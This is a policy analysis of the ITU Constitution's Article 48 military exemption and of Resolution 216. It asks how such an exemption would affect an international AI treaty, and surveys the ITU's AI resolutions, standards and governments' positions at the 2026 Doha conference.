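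Article 6 obliges governments to follow the ITU's treaties, except where Article 48 exempts them. The last two clauses of Article 48 are weak because each government judges for itself what is possible, but they do have some force. The Radio Regulations Board argued in ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022) that they show the exemption is not complete.

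The exemption is as old as international radio law. Article 21 of the 1906 Berlin convention freed naval and military stations from all but two duties. They had to give distress calls absolute priority and, like all other stations, avoid disturbing others as far as possible. Under the 1927 Washington convention, the duty on distress calls also applied only "so far as possible". Later treaties, including the 1982 convention that the present Constitution replaced, kept this wording with small changes.

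The exemption has done less damage than its wording suggests, because armed forces also need frequencies free of interference. Other governments have to respect a military frequency only if it is in the Master Register. According to ITU minutes, Italy asked the Board in March 2026 for more time to bring its SICRAL-2A and SICRAL-3A satellite networks into use. It used the same procedure as civilian operators, although Space Intel Report describes the Sicral 3 satellites as military satellites of the Italian Defence Ministry. Italy apparently chose to follow the rules and be protected by them rather than rely on the exemption.

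### Invoking the article to end an inquiry

Other governments have tried to get both. When the Radiocommunication Bureau asked for proof that a registered satellite had come into use in time, some governments replied that the network was military. The 2015 radio conference had concluded that neither the Bureau nor the Board could request further information once a government had explicitly invoked Article 48, so the inquiry ended and the entry stayed in the register. Kratos' *Article 48 of the ITU Constitution*, a reprint of trade journalism, reported that some governments had invoked Article 48 to hide that they had nothing in orbit, and others to shield commercial broadcasts.

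In 2018 Germany challenged India's use of Article 48 for four satellite networks at 48 degrees east. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 77th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018) records that the Board took note of the clause on public services and invited India to respond. India argued that public information should not decide such questions. According to a later ITU document, Germany accepted this in principle but pointed out that the information in this case came from Indian officials, whose public statements about the networks seemed to contradict the military claim. The Board's agenda for that November also included a complaint from Norway about Article 48 and the YAHSAT-G6-17.5W network.

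By July 2022 the Board had identified two main kinds of alleged abuse: invoking Article 48 after an investigation had begun, and invoking it for frequencies that no military installation used. It had also heard of governments that objected to a neighbour's planned station and then cited the article to avoid describing the station they wanted to protect, so the neighbour could not design around it. The Board considered invoking the article solely to stop an investigation incompatible with the Constitution, but it felt unable to decide individual cases without clearer instructions from governments.

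### Resolution 216

The governments responded at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest by adopting a resolution on military frequencies on 11 October 2022, according to the Romanian news agency Agerpres (2022). The table compares the Board's requests with the text of ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023).

| The Board's request | Resolution 216 |
|---|---|
| States must use exempt frequencies exclusively for military installations | States must use them for military installations; the word "exclusively" does not appear |
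| No exemption for frequencies with mixed use | The ordinary rules apply if non-military installations use the frequency; states should consider keeping the two uses on separate frequencies |
| The Bureau and the Board may ask questions and then apply the ordinary rules | They may, but a state can withhold anything that might harm its defence installations, and an appeal suspends the Board's decision |
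| Only recorded frequencies get international protection | Agreed |

The resolution improved the rules by requiring a government to invoke Article 48 explicitly and to withdraw the claim when military use ends. It also lets the Bureau question a claim, provided the Bureau gives reasons. The conference was more lenient about old claims. European governments had proposed in ITU (2022) that any clarification should apply to both past and new invocations, but the conference only urged governments to review past ones. It let them withdraw doubtful claims before 20 November 2023 without having to supply further information.

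The appeal is the weakest part. It goes to the next radio conference, so a government that lost before the Board in early 2028 could keep its exemption until 2030 or 2031. The resolution also presumes that governments invoke the article in good faith. A resolution can explain Article 48 but can't amend it.

The Doha conference in November 2026 is not publicly known to have changed either text. In March the African states had proposed leaving the whole Constitution and Convention unchanged, according to ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Governments had an occasion to revise Resolution 216, because the Secretary-General had to report to the conference on how it was working. Gibson mentions agreements on space communications, but the Final Acts, which would show any revision, are not public.

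### The same clause in an AI treaty

If negotiators copied Article 48 and replaced "radio installations" with "AI systems and computing clusters", states would keep their entire freedom over military systems and clusters. They would still follow the rules on incidents and cross-border harm so far as possible. When a military system served the public, they would in general follow the ordinary rules.

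Defence ministries already commonly use commercial models. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the move in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

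The developers trained these models largely for the public, so the training runs and the public versions should stay under the treaty. Resolution 216 supports this reading, because a claim under Article 48 covers particular frequencies, not everything their operator owns. Only the copy on the military network would be exempt. But the ministry could retrain that copy, remove its safeguards or connect it to weapons without telling anybody, and the contract would set the main outside limits on its use. The February dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a company over such limits. If a developer has published its model for download, there may be no contract.

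A government-owned training cluster is harder to classify. The El Capitan supercomputer in California belongs to the US Department of Energy, not to the armed forces, but its main task is to help maintain nuclear weapons. The 2015 radio conference noted that Article 48 refers to "military radio installations", not to stations that serve governmental purposes in general. By that reasoning, the treaty would cover a science ministry's cluster but would exempt El Capitan for its weapons work, though perhaps not for anything else. A government could keep a national AI project out of the register by handing it to the defence ministry.

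A government might train a model under the military exemption and later offer it to the public, at which point the clause on public services would apply. This works tolerably well for radio, since a frequency can return to civilian rules at any time and the operator can supply the missing details. But the clause would often apply too late for AI, because other governments would have had no notice of the training and nobody outside could have halted it.

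It is hard to decide how much of a private lab's work a defence contract should exempt. Suppose a run uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the illustrative threshold for registration, and a tenth of the computation serves the contract. If the contract exempts the whole run, a small military order lets a large commercial project go unregistered. If the treaty subtracts only the military part, 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations remain and the developer must still register. But a developer that labelled 55 percent of the run as military would have only 0.9 × 10²⁶ left, which is below the threshold. It would be better for the treaty to count all the computation in any run that has a civilian purpose.

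Only a government can invoke Article 48, so the lab could not claim the exemption itself. This is a limited safeguard, because the government may want to protect the lab's secrets as much as the lab does. Under a procedure like that of Resolution 216, the government could refuse to describe the contract and, if a board ruled against it, appeal to a conference. By the time the conference decided, the lab would have finished the training run and probably replaced the model.

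### Exclusions in other AI laws

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that any public or private body supplies or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A private lab's military-only system is therefore outside the Act. According to its preamble, the Act does cover systems supplied for both military and civilian purposes. The Radio Regulations Board asked for the same word, "exclusively", but did not get it.

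The Council of Europe's convention on AI exempts more than Article 48 does. It excludes national defence entirely, without a duty to comply as far as possible. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. An AI treaty with the research exclusion could hardly regulate training, whether military or civilian.

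### With an exemption or without one

Supporters of an exemption argue that the major powers would not join without it. The history of radio law supports this argument, as do both European texts, whose members trust one another far more than the United States and China do. Governments also legitimately fear disclosure, because a register that showed where an army trained its models would give an enemy a list of targets. According to de Selding's *Russia to international regulators*, Russia told the Radio Regulations Board in July 2025 that European countries whose satellites served both civilians and Ukraine's military had lost the right to protest if Russia jammed those satellites. Russia could make the same argument about a data centre that served both.

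Still, the United States, Russia and China have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds their armed forces and lets inspectors visit military sites. The precedent is limited because many generals had come to think chemical weapons were not worth keeping, and few would say the same of AI. But it does show that a demand for a military exemption is a bargaining position, and governments may drop it if they fear the weapon more than they want it.

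Opponents argue that a military exemption leaves the most dangerous uses outside the rules. An ITU text on satellite navigation lends this some support, because it condemned interference but made an exception for security and defence. The RNT Foundation, an advocacy group, asked in *ITU* (2024) what other reason a country would have to jam the signals. It added that the ITU could at least have limited the exception to a country's own territory.

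How much a military exemption weakens a duty depends on the duty. An incident-reporting system would lose some important cases but would still collect civilian ones, and evaluators could still test the commercial models that ministries buy. A register would have gaps, though everyone would know they existed. The exemption would do the most damage to a duty to halt dangerous training. If a model is dangerous because its developers might lose control of it, it is just as dangerous when the developers are military. Neither the United States nor China would stop its companies while it suspected that the other's army was still training such models, so the opponents are right about this duty, and a blanket exemption would defeat its purpose.

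### Narrower drafting

The most promising compromise is to exempt use but not training. A government would register every run above the threshold, including military ones, and could then use the finished model as it liked. This would protect operational secrets, which armed forces probably value most, while keeping the largest projects visible. But the treaty would still have to specify when an update counts as a new run, and it would not cover a ministry that made a registered model more dangerous with a small amount of further training.

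A government that refused to identify its military runs could instead declare the total number of chips it had set aside for military work. Other governments could roughly check that figure against chip sales and electricity use. There is a precedent in the standard nuclear inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. The state must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use.

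Negotiators could also copy the Board's rule that only recorded frequencies get protection. If registration gave a model access to foreign markets, an exempt model would not have that access until its developer registered it in full. This would matter to a company like OpenAI or Google, which sells to far more civilian customers than military ones, but it would have no effect on an army that trained a model for itself.

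Whatever the exemption covers, a government should have to claim it before training starts, and a ruling against the claim should take effect even while an appeal is pending. The major powers would resist the second condition because a mistaken ruling could expose a real military secret, and winning the appeal would not undo the disclosure. A suitable compromise would be to pause the disputed training run during the appeal, disclose nothing about it, and decide the appeal within weeks.

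## What does the ITU do on AI today?

The ITU already has a large AI programme, but nothing in it obliges a developer of frontier models to do anything. In 2025 the Secretary-General had staff map all of the organisation's work on AI, and they found more than 100 activities. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which went to the Council's spring session, groups them into three pillars:

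- Solutions and knowledge. This pillar includes the AI for Good platform, a public database of more than 800 AI projects across the UN, and a map that shows where people live beyond the reach of mobile disaster warnings. The map has results for 33 countries so far.
- Skills and capacity. The ITU trains officials, teachers and students, mainly from developing countries, and helps governments assess how ready they are to use AI.
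- Standards and policy. Study groups write technical standards, while staff survey national AI policies and advise regulators.

The training depends heavily on partners and outside money. The ITU says its AI Skills Coalition has 70 partners offering more than 200 courses in 13 languages. The ITU is working with Google's charitable arm and a foundation linked to the musician will.i.am to set up AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Japan paid for workshops that trained 253 people from 16 countries in 2025.

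One course on regulation began in Geneva in October 2025. Participants study ethics, cybersecurity and law, and draft five-year plans for AI governance. The European Union is sponsoring the course in other regions, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). The training would better prepare officials to apply an AI treaty, but a general course won't teach them to judge a developer's safety tests.

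The ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, some of which are unfinished drafts. More than 150 are published Recommendations from its multimedia group, Study Group 21, on topics such as video surveillance and intelligent vehicles. Other study groups work on AI for running networks, predicting call quality and managing cities, and on measuring AI's environmental footprint. Most of this work treats AI as a component of some other system.

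### Three resolutions with one limit

The programme's main authority is *Resolution 214* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. It was the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. The members decided that the ITU should continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and foster networks on which others can deploy AI. They told the Secretary-General to concentrate on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. The Secretary-General must also share advice with developing countries, work with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development, and report to the Council every year.

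The resolution does not contain the words "safety" or "risk"; the nearest phrase is "opportunities and challenges". It does not direct the ITU to test models, set limits for developers or prepare a treaty, and it restricts all work to the ITU's "mandate and core competencies". The members also noted that UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of two other standards organisations were already working on AI principles and standards.

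The limit is looser for promoting AI than for restricting it. The resolution supports AI for sustainable development in general, so the ITU can help a farmer or a hospital use AI that has little to do with telecommunications, but it has no comparable authority to examine whether that AI is dangerous.

Two years later, in New Delhi, the standardization assembly adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024). It directs study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications when they write Recommendations, best practices and assessment procedures, and to update their AI standards as the technology changes. It mentions security, reliability and trustworthiness, which gives study groups somewhat more guidance than Resolution 214 does. But it applies these terms only to AI in telecommunications and doesn't cover general-purpose models or the companies that train them.

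Some governments have wanted stronger language. *New Res (AI)*, from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), proposed a resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". China provided the lead contact, with support from India, Malaysia and Iran. Resolution 101 has a milder title, which refers to AI "in support of" telecommunications. Even the APT title would have kept safety work within the telecommunication sector.

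The third resolution, Resolution 91, came from the 2025 development conference in Baku. Egypt proposed it and guided it through more than ten days of negotiations, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Under the text ITU published, the development sector helps countries build the infrastructure that AI needs, assess their readiness and exchange experience. The members added that this work "should remain aligned with the mandate set forth in Resolution 214". The resolution binds governments no more than other ITU resolutions do, although MEA Tech Watch called it a "binding recommendation".

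Resolution 214 therefore sets the limits for the other two, which helps explain why governments fought over revising it in Doha in November 2026. The priorities Gibson reports from that conference have much the same emphasis, with AI standards meant to make networks more efficient and resilient.

### AI for Good

AI for Good is the ITU's best-known AI activity. It began in 2017 as a summit in Geneva to find practical uses of AI for the UN's development goals. It now runs all year, with webinars, start-up competitions, a robotics contest for young people and an online network of more than 55,000 members. The ITU says that more than 50 UN bodies support it and that the Swiss government co-convened the 2025 summit. Corporate sponsors provide part of the money, and companies also contribute in other ways, as Deloitte did by helping to prepare the platform's 2025 report on AI's impact.

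The summits have led to some technical work. According to Wikipedia's *ITU AI for Good*, discussions at the first summit led to an ITU group on machine learning in 5G networks, and the 2018 summit led to a group on AI for health with the World Health Organization.

The latest AI for Good summit took place from 7 to 10 July 2026. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 attendees from 177 countries for the whole week, which included a separate forum on digital development. *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland* (Richardson, 2026) estimates about 4,000 at the summit itself. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in the same week.

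The summit had two main results. One was the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its members called for action on trust, access to AI and practical uses. The other was a Focus Group on Agentic AI, which will develop ways to identify AI agents and keep their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. The ITU announced no safety commitments by frontier developers.

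Salesforce sells AI agents, so one co-chair has a commercial interest in the commission's subject. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the ITU's leadership on AI but stressed that they needed a meaningful part in the commission's work.

Critics more often say that the summit is a showcase for industry. Of the 150 exhibitors in 2025, 100 focused on robotics, according to Rocking Robots' *AI for Good 2025 call for standards en collaboration* (2025). Richardson, who was not hostile to the event, described the 2026 summit as more of an opportunity than the UN dialogue for companies, academics and countries to show off their AI.

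Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who gave a keynote in 2025, was much harsher. Shortly before the talk, organisers asked Birhane to remove references to Israel, Palestine and genocide and to change criticism of technology companies. By Birhane's count, as reported by Wikipedia, 45 percent of main-stage speakers came from industry and under 10 percent from academia and civil society combined. Birhane, in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, accused the summit of promoting commercial products and "parading robots". Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that a corporate agenda had completely taken over the event.

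The ITU replied that speakers were welcome to give their personal views but did not deny asking for cuts, according to Coda Story. On the wider complaint, the ITU argues publicly that the summit brings governments, academics and civil society together with industry and gives developing countries a voice in discussions of AI governance. It openly calls the summit a "global showcase" and points to exhibits on healthcare, disaster response and food security.

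That is a reasonable defence of a trade fair with a social purpose, and Resolution 214 asked the ITU to promote useful AI. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the keynote. An organisation that depends on companies for sponsorship, speakers and exhibits would find it awkward to publish a finding that one of them had broken a safety rule. The ITU could separate promotion from enforcement, but it has had no reason to do so yet.

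### Inside two AI standards

ITU Recommendation Y.3172, approved in June 2019, shows what the standards work produces. It describes how to fit machine learning into a telecommunication network. Suppose a mobile operator wants software to predict which masts will be overloaded at six in the evening and to move capacity to them. Y.3172 breaks the job into a chain of seven parts:

1. A source, such as a mast, produces data.
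2. A collector gathers the data.
3. A preprocessor cleans the data and puts it into a usable form.
4. A model makes the prediction.
5. A policy stage applies the operator's rules to the prediction, for instance to limit its effect on the live network.
6. A distributor sends the resulting instructions to the right places.
7. A sink, which may be the same mast, carries them out.

The standard also describes a management function that sets up and supervises the chain, and a "sandbox", a separate environment where the operator can train and test models before using them on real traffic. Because the standard defines what each part should do, equipment from different manufacturers can work together. Y.3172 does not require a particular kind of model or a minimum accuracy, and it does not specify which sandbox results should stop a deployment.

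A companion standard from 2020, Y.3173, grades how far an operator has automated its network. At level 0, people do everything. At level 5, the system does all five kinds of work: working out what the operator wants, collecting data, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A treaty clause against "full autonomous control" of networks, like the one Richard Hill proposed, could use such a scale to define "full". But the scale measures how much work people have handed over, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A very simple program could run a small network at level 5, while a model capable of serious cyberattacks might only advise the engineers at level 1.

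### What a frontier safety rule would need

A safety rule for frontier models would need at least three technical parts. A capability threshold defines the ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, that triggers a duty. An evaluation method sets out how to test whether the model has that ability. Security requirements protect the model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

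| Part of the rule | What it would have to specify | Closest ITU work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability and the level that triggers a duty | Y.3173's levels of network automation | They do not measure danger |
| Evaluation method | Tasks, tools, time, scoring and how hard testers must try to draw out an ability | Study Group 21's methods for evaluating AI models | They centre on applications and general trustworthiness |
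| Security of model weights | Who may have access, and which attackers the defences must withstand | Study Group 17's work on security for AI agents | It covers threats, trust and identity, not theft from developers |

Study Group 21 does the ITU work closest to testing AI for dangerous abilities. According to ITU's 2025 report, it is developing methods for evaluating models, datasets and services, including testing frameworks and benchmarks of trustworthiness. Its experts could extend these methods to dangerous abilities, since a Recommendation can specify a test for cyberattack skills as easily as one for image recognition. They would need people who have tested frontier models, and they would have to keep some test tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. ITU Recommendations are public, so the standard could describe how to build and run a test but leave out those tasks.

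The Focus Group on Agentic AI is the other candidate, because it covers the behaviour of agents throughout their life cycle. Focus groups can admit outside experts, which is useful for a new subject, but they cannot adopt Recommendations, so their drafts must go to a study group. About a year and a half passed between the creation of the 5G focus group and the approval of Y.3172, which is faster than an ITU treaty but slower than the release of new models.

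Other organisations are ahead of the ITU on general AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write theirs in a joint committee where national standards bodies vote, rather than governments as such. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, assign responsibility for them and check its own controls. Independent auditors can certify compliance. But the standard applies equally to a frontier developer and a bank, and lets each decide what level of risk is acceptable.

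The ITU mostly cooperates with ISO and IEC on AI. The three organisations have published a shared database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications, including some from the engineering association IEEE. They held their second AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025.

National bodies and the developers themselves hold much of the practical knowledge of frontier testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models with the developers' cooperation. In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements for generative AI services in 2024 that include numerical pass rates for safety tests, although many of the tests concern forbidden content. The research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights in 2024, the highest meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The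 ITU could help turn such work into a common international text, but it would be wise to let the people who do the testing write the first draft.

### From voluntary standard to legal duty

An ITU standard on frontier testing would be voluntary at first. Governments have four main ways to make such a standard compulsory.

The most direct way to make an ITU Recommendation binding is to incorporate it by reference in the Radio Regulations, which binds governments to one particular version. When a study group revises the Recommendation, the old version remains in force until a radio conference accepts the new one. This gives operators certainty about the rules, but it would be a serious drawback for tests of frontier models, which may need changes every few months. The method also works only for radio, so governments could use it for AI that chooses a transmitter's frequencies, but not for a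 test of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

National law can go much further, because a parliament can copy any standard it likes. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Three European organisations write those standards and often adopt ISO and IEC texts, so an ITU Recommendation would have to go through one of them. In 2025 California took a lighter approach, requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and explain how they incorporate national and international standards. They do not have to follow every part of a relevant standard.

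A government could also buy AI services only from developers that protect their model weights to an agreed level and let independent evaluators check this. Members of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement must, where appropriate, base their technical specifications on international standards, so they could apply an ITU standard through tenders without passing a new law. Developers that want large public contracts would have a reason to comply. But a developer can decline a contract, and a government that urgently wants the best model may waive the conditions.

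By contrast, a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Community, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. A voluntary international food standard allowed other species to be sold as sardines if a qualifier was added to the name, and the judges held that the European Community should have based its rule on that standard.

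For AI, this agreement could restrain strict governments more than lax ones. It does not require countries to adopt AI rules. A country whose rules match an international standard gets some protection from legal challenge, while one that demands tougher tests may have to explain why the standard is not enough. A weak ITU standard could therefore make strong national rules harder to defend. But the agreement covers only goods, so it would apply to a robot that contains an AI model but probably not to a model that customers use over the internet. The trade rules for services are looser.

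Standards could supply much of what frontier AI rules need in countries that want them. Study groups could agree on how to count the operations in a training run, what an incident report must contain and how to conduct an evaluation. Each government could then write these standards into its own law without waiting for the ITU to amend its Constitution. This would help smaller countries most, since few of them could design a test for frontier models on their own.

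A useful danger threshold would be much harder to get through a Recommendation. Companies help write Recommendations and study groups look for consensus, so a developer could hold out against a threshold that would stop its next model. Even if a study group agreed on one, the duty to halt would exist only where a national law created it.

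## Which governments want AI rules at the ITU, and which do not?

Many governments want the ITU to do more on AI, but none appears to have proposed that it regulate frontier models. Developing countries mostly ask it for training, infrastructure and a say in decisions. European governments want it to keep to telecommunications. The United States helped write the ITU's first AI resolution in 2022, but in 2026 it tried to bar the organisation from supporting AI governance at all.

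### The appeal of a universal body

Every ITU member has one vote. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, nearly all of which belong to the ITU. On paper, they could supply the 120 votes needed to amend the ITU Constitution at a conference as large as the one in Doha. They have no such power in AI governance bodies with limited membership, such as the G7 or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

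Most developing countries were also missing from the early talks on AI. In September 2024, an advisory body set up by UN Secretary-General António Guterres looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. 118 countries, most of them developing, had taken part in none.

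That count is out of date because later summits have drawn in more governments. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. At the New Delhi summit a year later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped that more than 80 would endorse the declaration, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Even 80 endorsements would leave out 114 of the ITU's 194 members, and a government that endorses a declaration may have had little part in writing it.

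The ITU's other attraction is aid. The AI resolution that MEA Tech Watch credits to Egypt's leadership in 2025 was about technical assistance. The Internet Society estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline. Ministers in countries where many people are offline have more urgent problems than the safety of the next American or Chinese model.

The ITU is also convenient because telecommunications ministries have dealt with it for decades and regional groups draft common positions for countries that could not staff every negotiation on their own. The African Telecommunications Union said that by the end of April 2026 it was working on about 65 draft proposals for Doha. Nigeria used one of the union's preparatory meetings to call for a united African voice on telecommunications and AI, ITEdgeNews reported.

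Having a vote does not guarantee influence, though. In Doha, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe unexpectedly lost his post as head of the ITU's development work to Nele Leosk of Estonia. As Alexander (2026) noted in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, the elections left no African in the top leadership, although Africa has more than 50 member states.

### A voice and assistance, or limits on models?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all governments. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2025), called for "the full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". It also named the bloc's core priorities, "first and foremost, the need for robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions".

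The G77 asked for "comprehensive international frameworks", which could include binding rules. It wanted these frameworks to uphold national sovereignty, equity and transparency, but it did not mention dangerous models, inspections or duties on developers. The emphasis on sovereignty makes it harder to argue for international inspectors in data centres.

India has been more explicit. In June 2026 its UN ambassador accepted that the risks of AI deserved rigorous study, but said they should not become the "sole focus" of the Independent International Scientific Panel (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He wanted the panel to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit and to avoid "policy prescription". He also said developing countries should be "not merely consumers of AI technologies, but active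 participants" in governing AI. India's preferences matter more than most countries' because it will host the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference.

The African proposal to leave the Constitution and Convention unchanged supports the same conclusion. According to ITU, 21 governments endorsed it, including Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. They may only have wanted to avoid reopening old disputes, but they did not ask for the amendment that rules on frontier developers would require.

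Developing countries do not oppose binding AI rules in principle. More than 120 states, most of them developing, have called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They have asked for it openly in UN disarmament meetings for years. Frontier models are a newer subject, and some governments may not have formed a view. Some members of the ITU's expert group on the telecommunication treaty supported Richard Hill's paper on the Red Lines call, but the group's report does not name them.

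Governments that mainly want aid might still accept limits in exchange for it. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined the protocol within two years. An AI treaty could similarly offer training, computing power and access to models. The ITU has little of this to give, so the offer would have to come mainly from the countries where AI developers are based.

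### The American attempt to narrow Resolution 214

The United States has long been willing to endorse AI principles at the UN but wary of new UN institutions. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It had more than 120 co-sponsors (Sullivan, 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). A month later, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential American paper that called any proposals for new UN panels, funds or mechanisms "premature".

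The Trump administration went further in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the scientific panel in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against what Guterres had presented as a way for all countries to engage "on an equal footing" (AP, 2026).

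The next dispute was over Resolution 214. In 2022, the United States and Canada had put forward one of the drafts behind it, and European governments had put forward another. In a March 2026 submission that ITU published, the United States opposed any change to the Constitution or Convention. It argued that members could better change the organisation's direction through "more dynamic mechanisms", meaning revisions to resolutions. It then proposed revising Resolution 214, and ITU posted the proposal on 25 October, fifteen days before the Doha conference opened.

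According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the proposal would have made three changes:

- It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- It would have deleted references to concerns that members share.
- It would have prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

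The first change is puzzling because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything. If the new term limited the resolution to such systems, the ITU would lose its clearest authority for its routine work on AI in phone networks, work that nobody seems to object to. But the United States may only have wanted a different name for AI. President Trump complained about the word "artificial" in a July 2025 speech and said the technology should have another name. Other governments would still have had reason to resist, since a new term would make it unclear whether the resolution covered the same systems as earlier UN and ITU texts.

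The third change would have had the largest effect. A broad ban could have ended the ITU's advice to regulators and its course on AI regulation. Developing countries want these services, so the United States was in conflict with them over assistance, although its larger concern was presumably regulation of American companies. The ban would also have prevented staff from doing preparatory work for a treaty, such as studying how a register of training runs might work.

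Still, the ban could not have stopped governments from negotiating an AI treaty or proposing an amendment to the Constitution, and an ordinary majority could have lifted it in 2030.

The United States did not want to weaken the ITU as a whole. It backed the re-election of Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American Secretary-General, who ran unopposed, and the State Department welcomed the result. The United States also won seats on the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board, as did China. Alexander, a former senior US official for internet policy, called the ITU one important institution where Europe and the Trump administration were cooperating.

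The United States has practical reasons to support Bogdan-Martin while opposing a wider mandate for the ITU. American companies need an ITU that handles satellite filings and spectrum competently, and the United States would rather have an American in charge of it than a candidate from Russia or China. The Secretary-General also has to carry out the resolutions that members adopt. But Bogdan-Martin and the US government do not entirely agree on AI. In July 2026, according to Aragba-Akpore (2026), she declared that "AI governance, innovation and digital development are not separate challenges". A few months later, the US government tried to make the ITU treat them separately.

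### Europe and the Internet Society

The European Union also wants a limited ITU, for different reasons. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union backed AI work within the ITU's mandate but opposed duplicating other bodies' work. It also opposed any increase, even for inflation, in the basic unit used to calculate members' contributions. The Council would try to keep ITU decisions "consistent with relevant regulatory and governance frameworks", and it cited the EU's AI Act as an example of the objectives it wanted to build on.

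The EU therefore does not object to AI regulation, but it has little reason to want the ITU to write it. Its own law already binds developers that sell in Europe, and they could cite a weak international text to argue against that law. At the General Assembly in 2025, Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and stressed that the panel should be independent and the dialogue open to more than governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

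European governments filed their own revision of Resolution 214 through their regional telecommunications body, and Australia filed another. Rutkowski described both as modest, along with the proposals from the African Telecommunications Union, the Arab states, and China, India and Viet Nam.

The Internet Society took a position close to Europe's. It supported ITU studies on AI if they stayed within the ITU's "technical remit" and did not duplicate the work of standards bodies or other UN processes. It is more worried that decisions about the internet will move from forums where engineers, companies and civil society take part to conferences where only governments vote. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, also expected a debate about the mandate. Its May slides, *IGO Updates* (2026), listed the "security, ethical, regulatory and policy considerations" of AI among the conference's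 hot topics.

The society's argument is strong for the internet, because the existing institutions work. Engineers agree on protocols in open meetings, networks adopt them voluntarily, and a government-run alternative could disrupt that system. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because no existing private or technical forum can make a developer register or stop a training run, although standards bodies can write technical methods and duplicating their work would be wasteful. Someone could reasonably oppose ITU control of internet addresses and support an intergovernmental treaty on frontier models. The better objection to the ITU's role in such a treaty is that its mandate and expertise are in telecommunications.

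### China and Russia

China has supported AI work at the ITU and the UN more consistently than the United States has, but neither country has asked for limits on frontier developers. China's joint proposal with India and Viet Nam was one of the modest ones, and the earlier APT proposal it helped lead did not go beyond telecommunications either.

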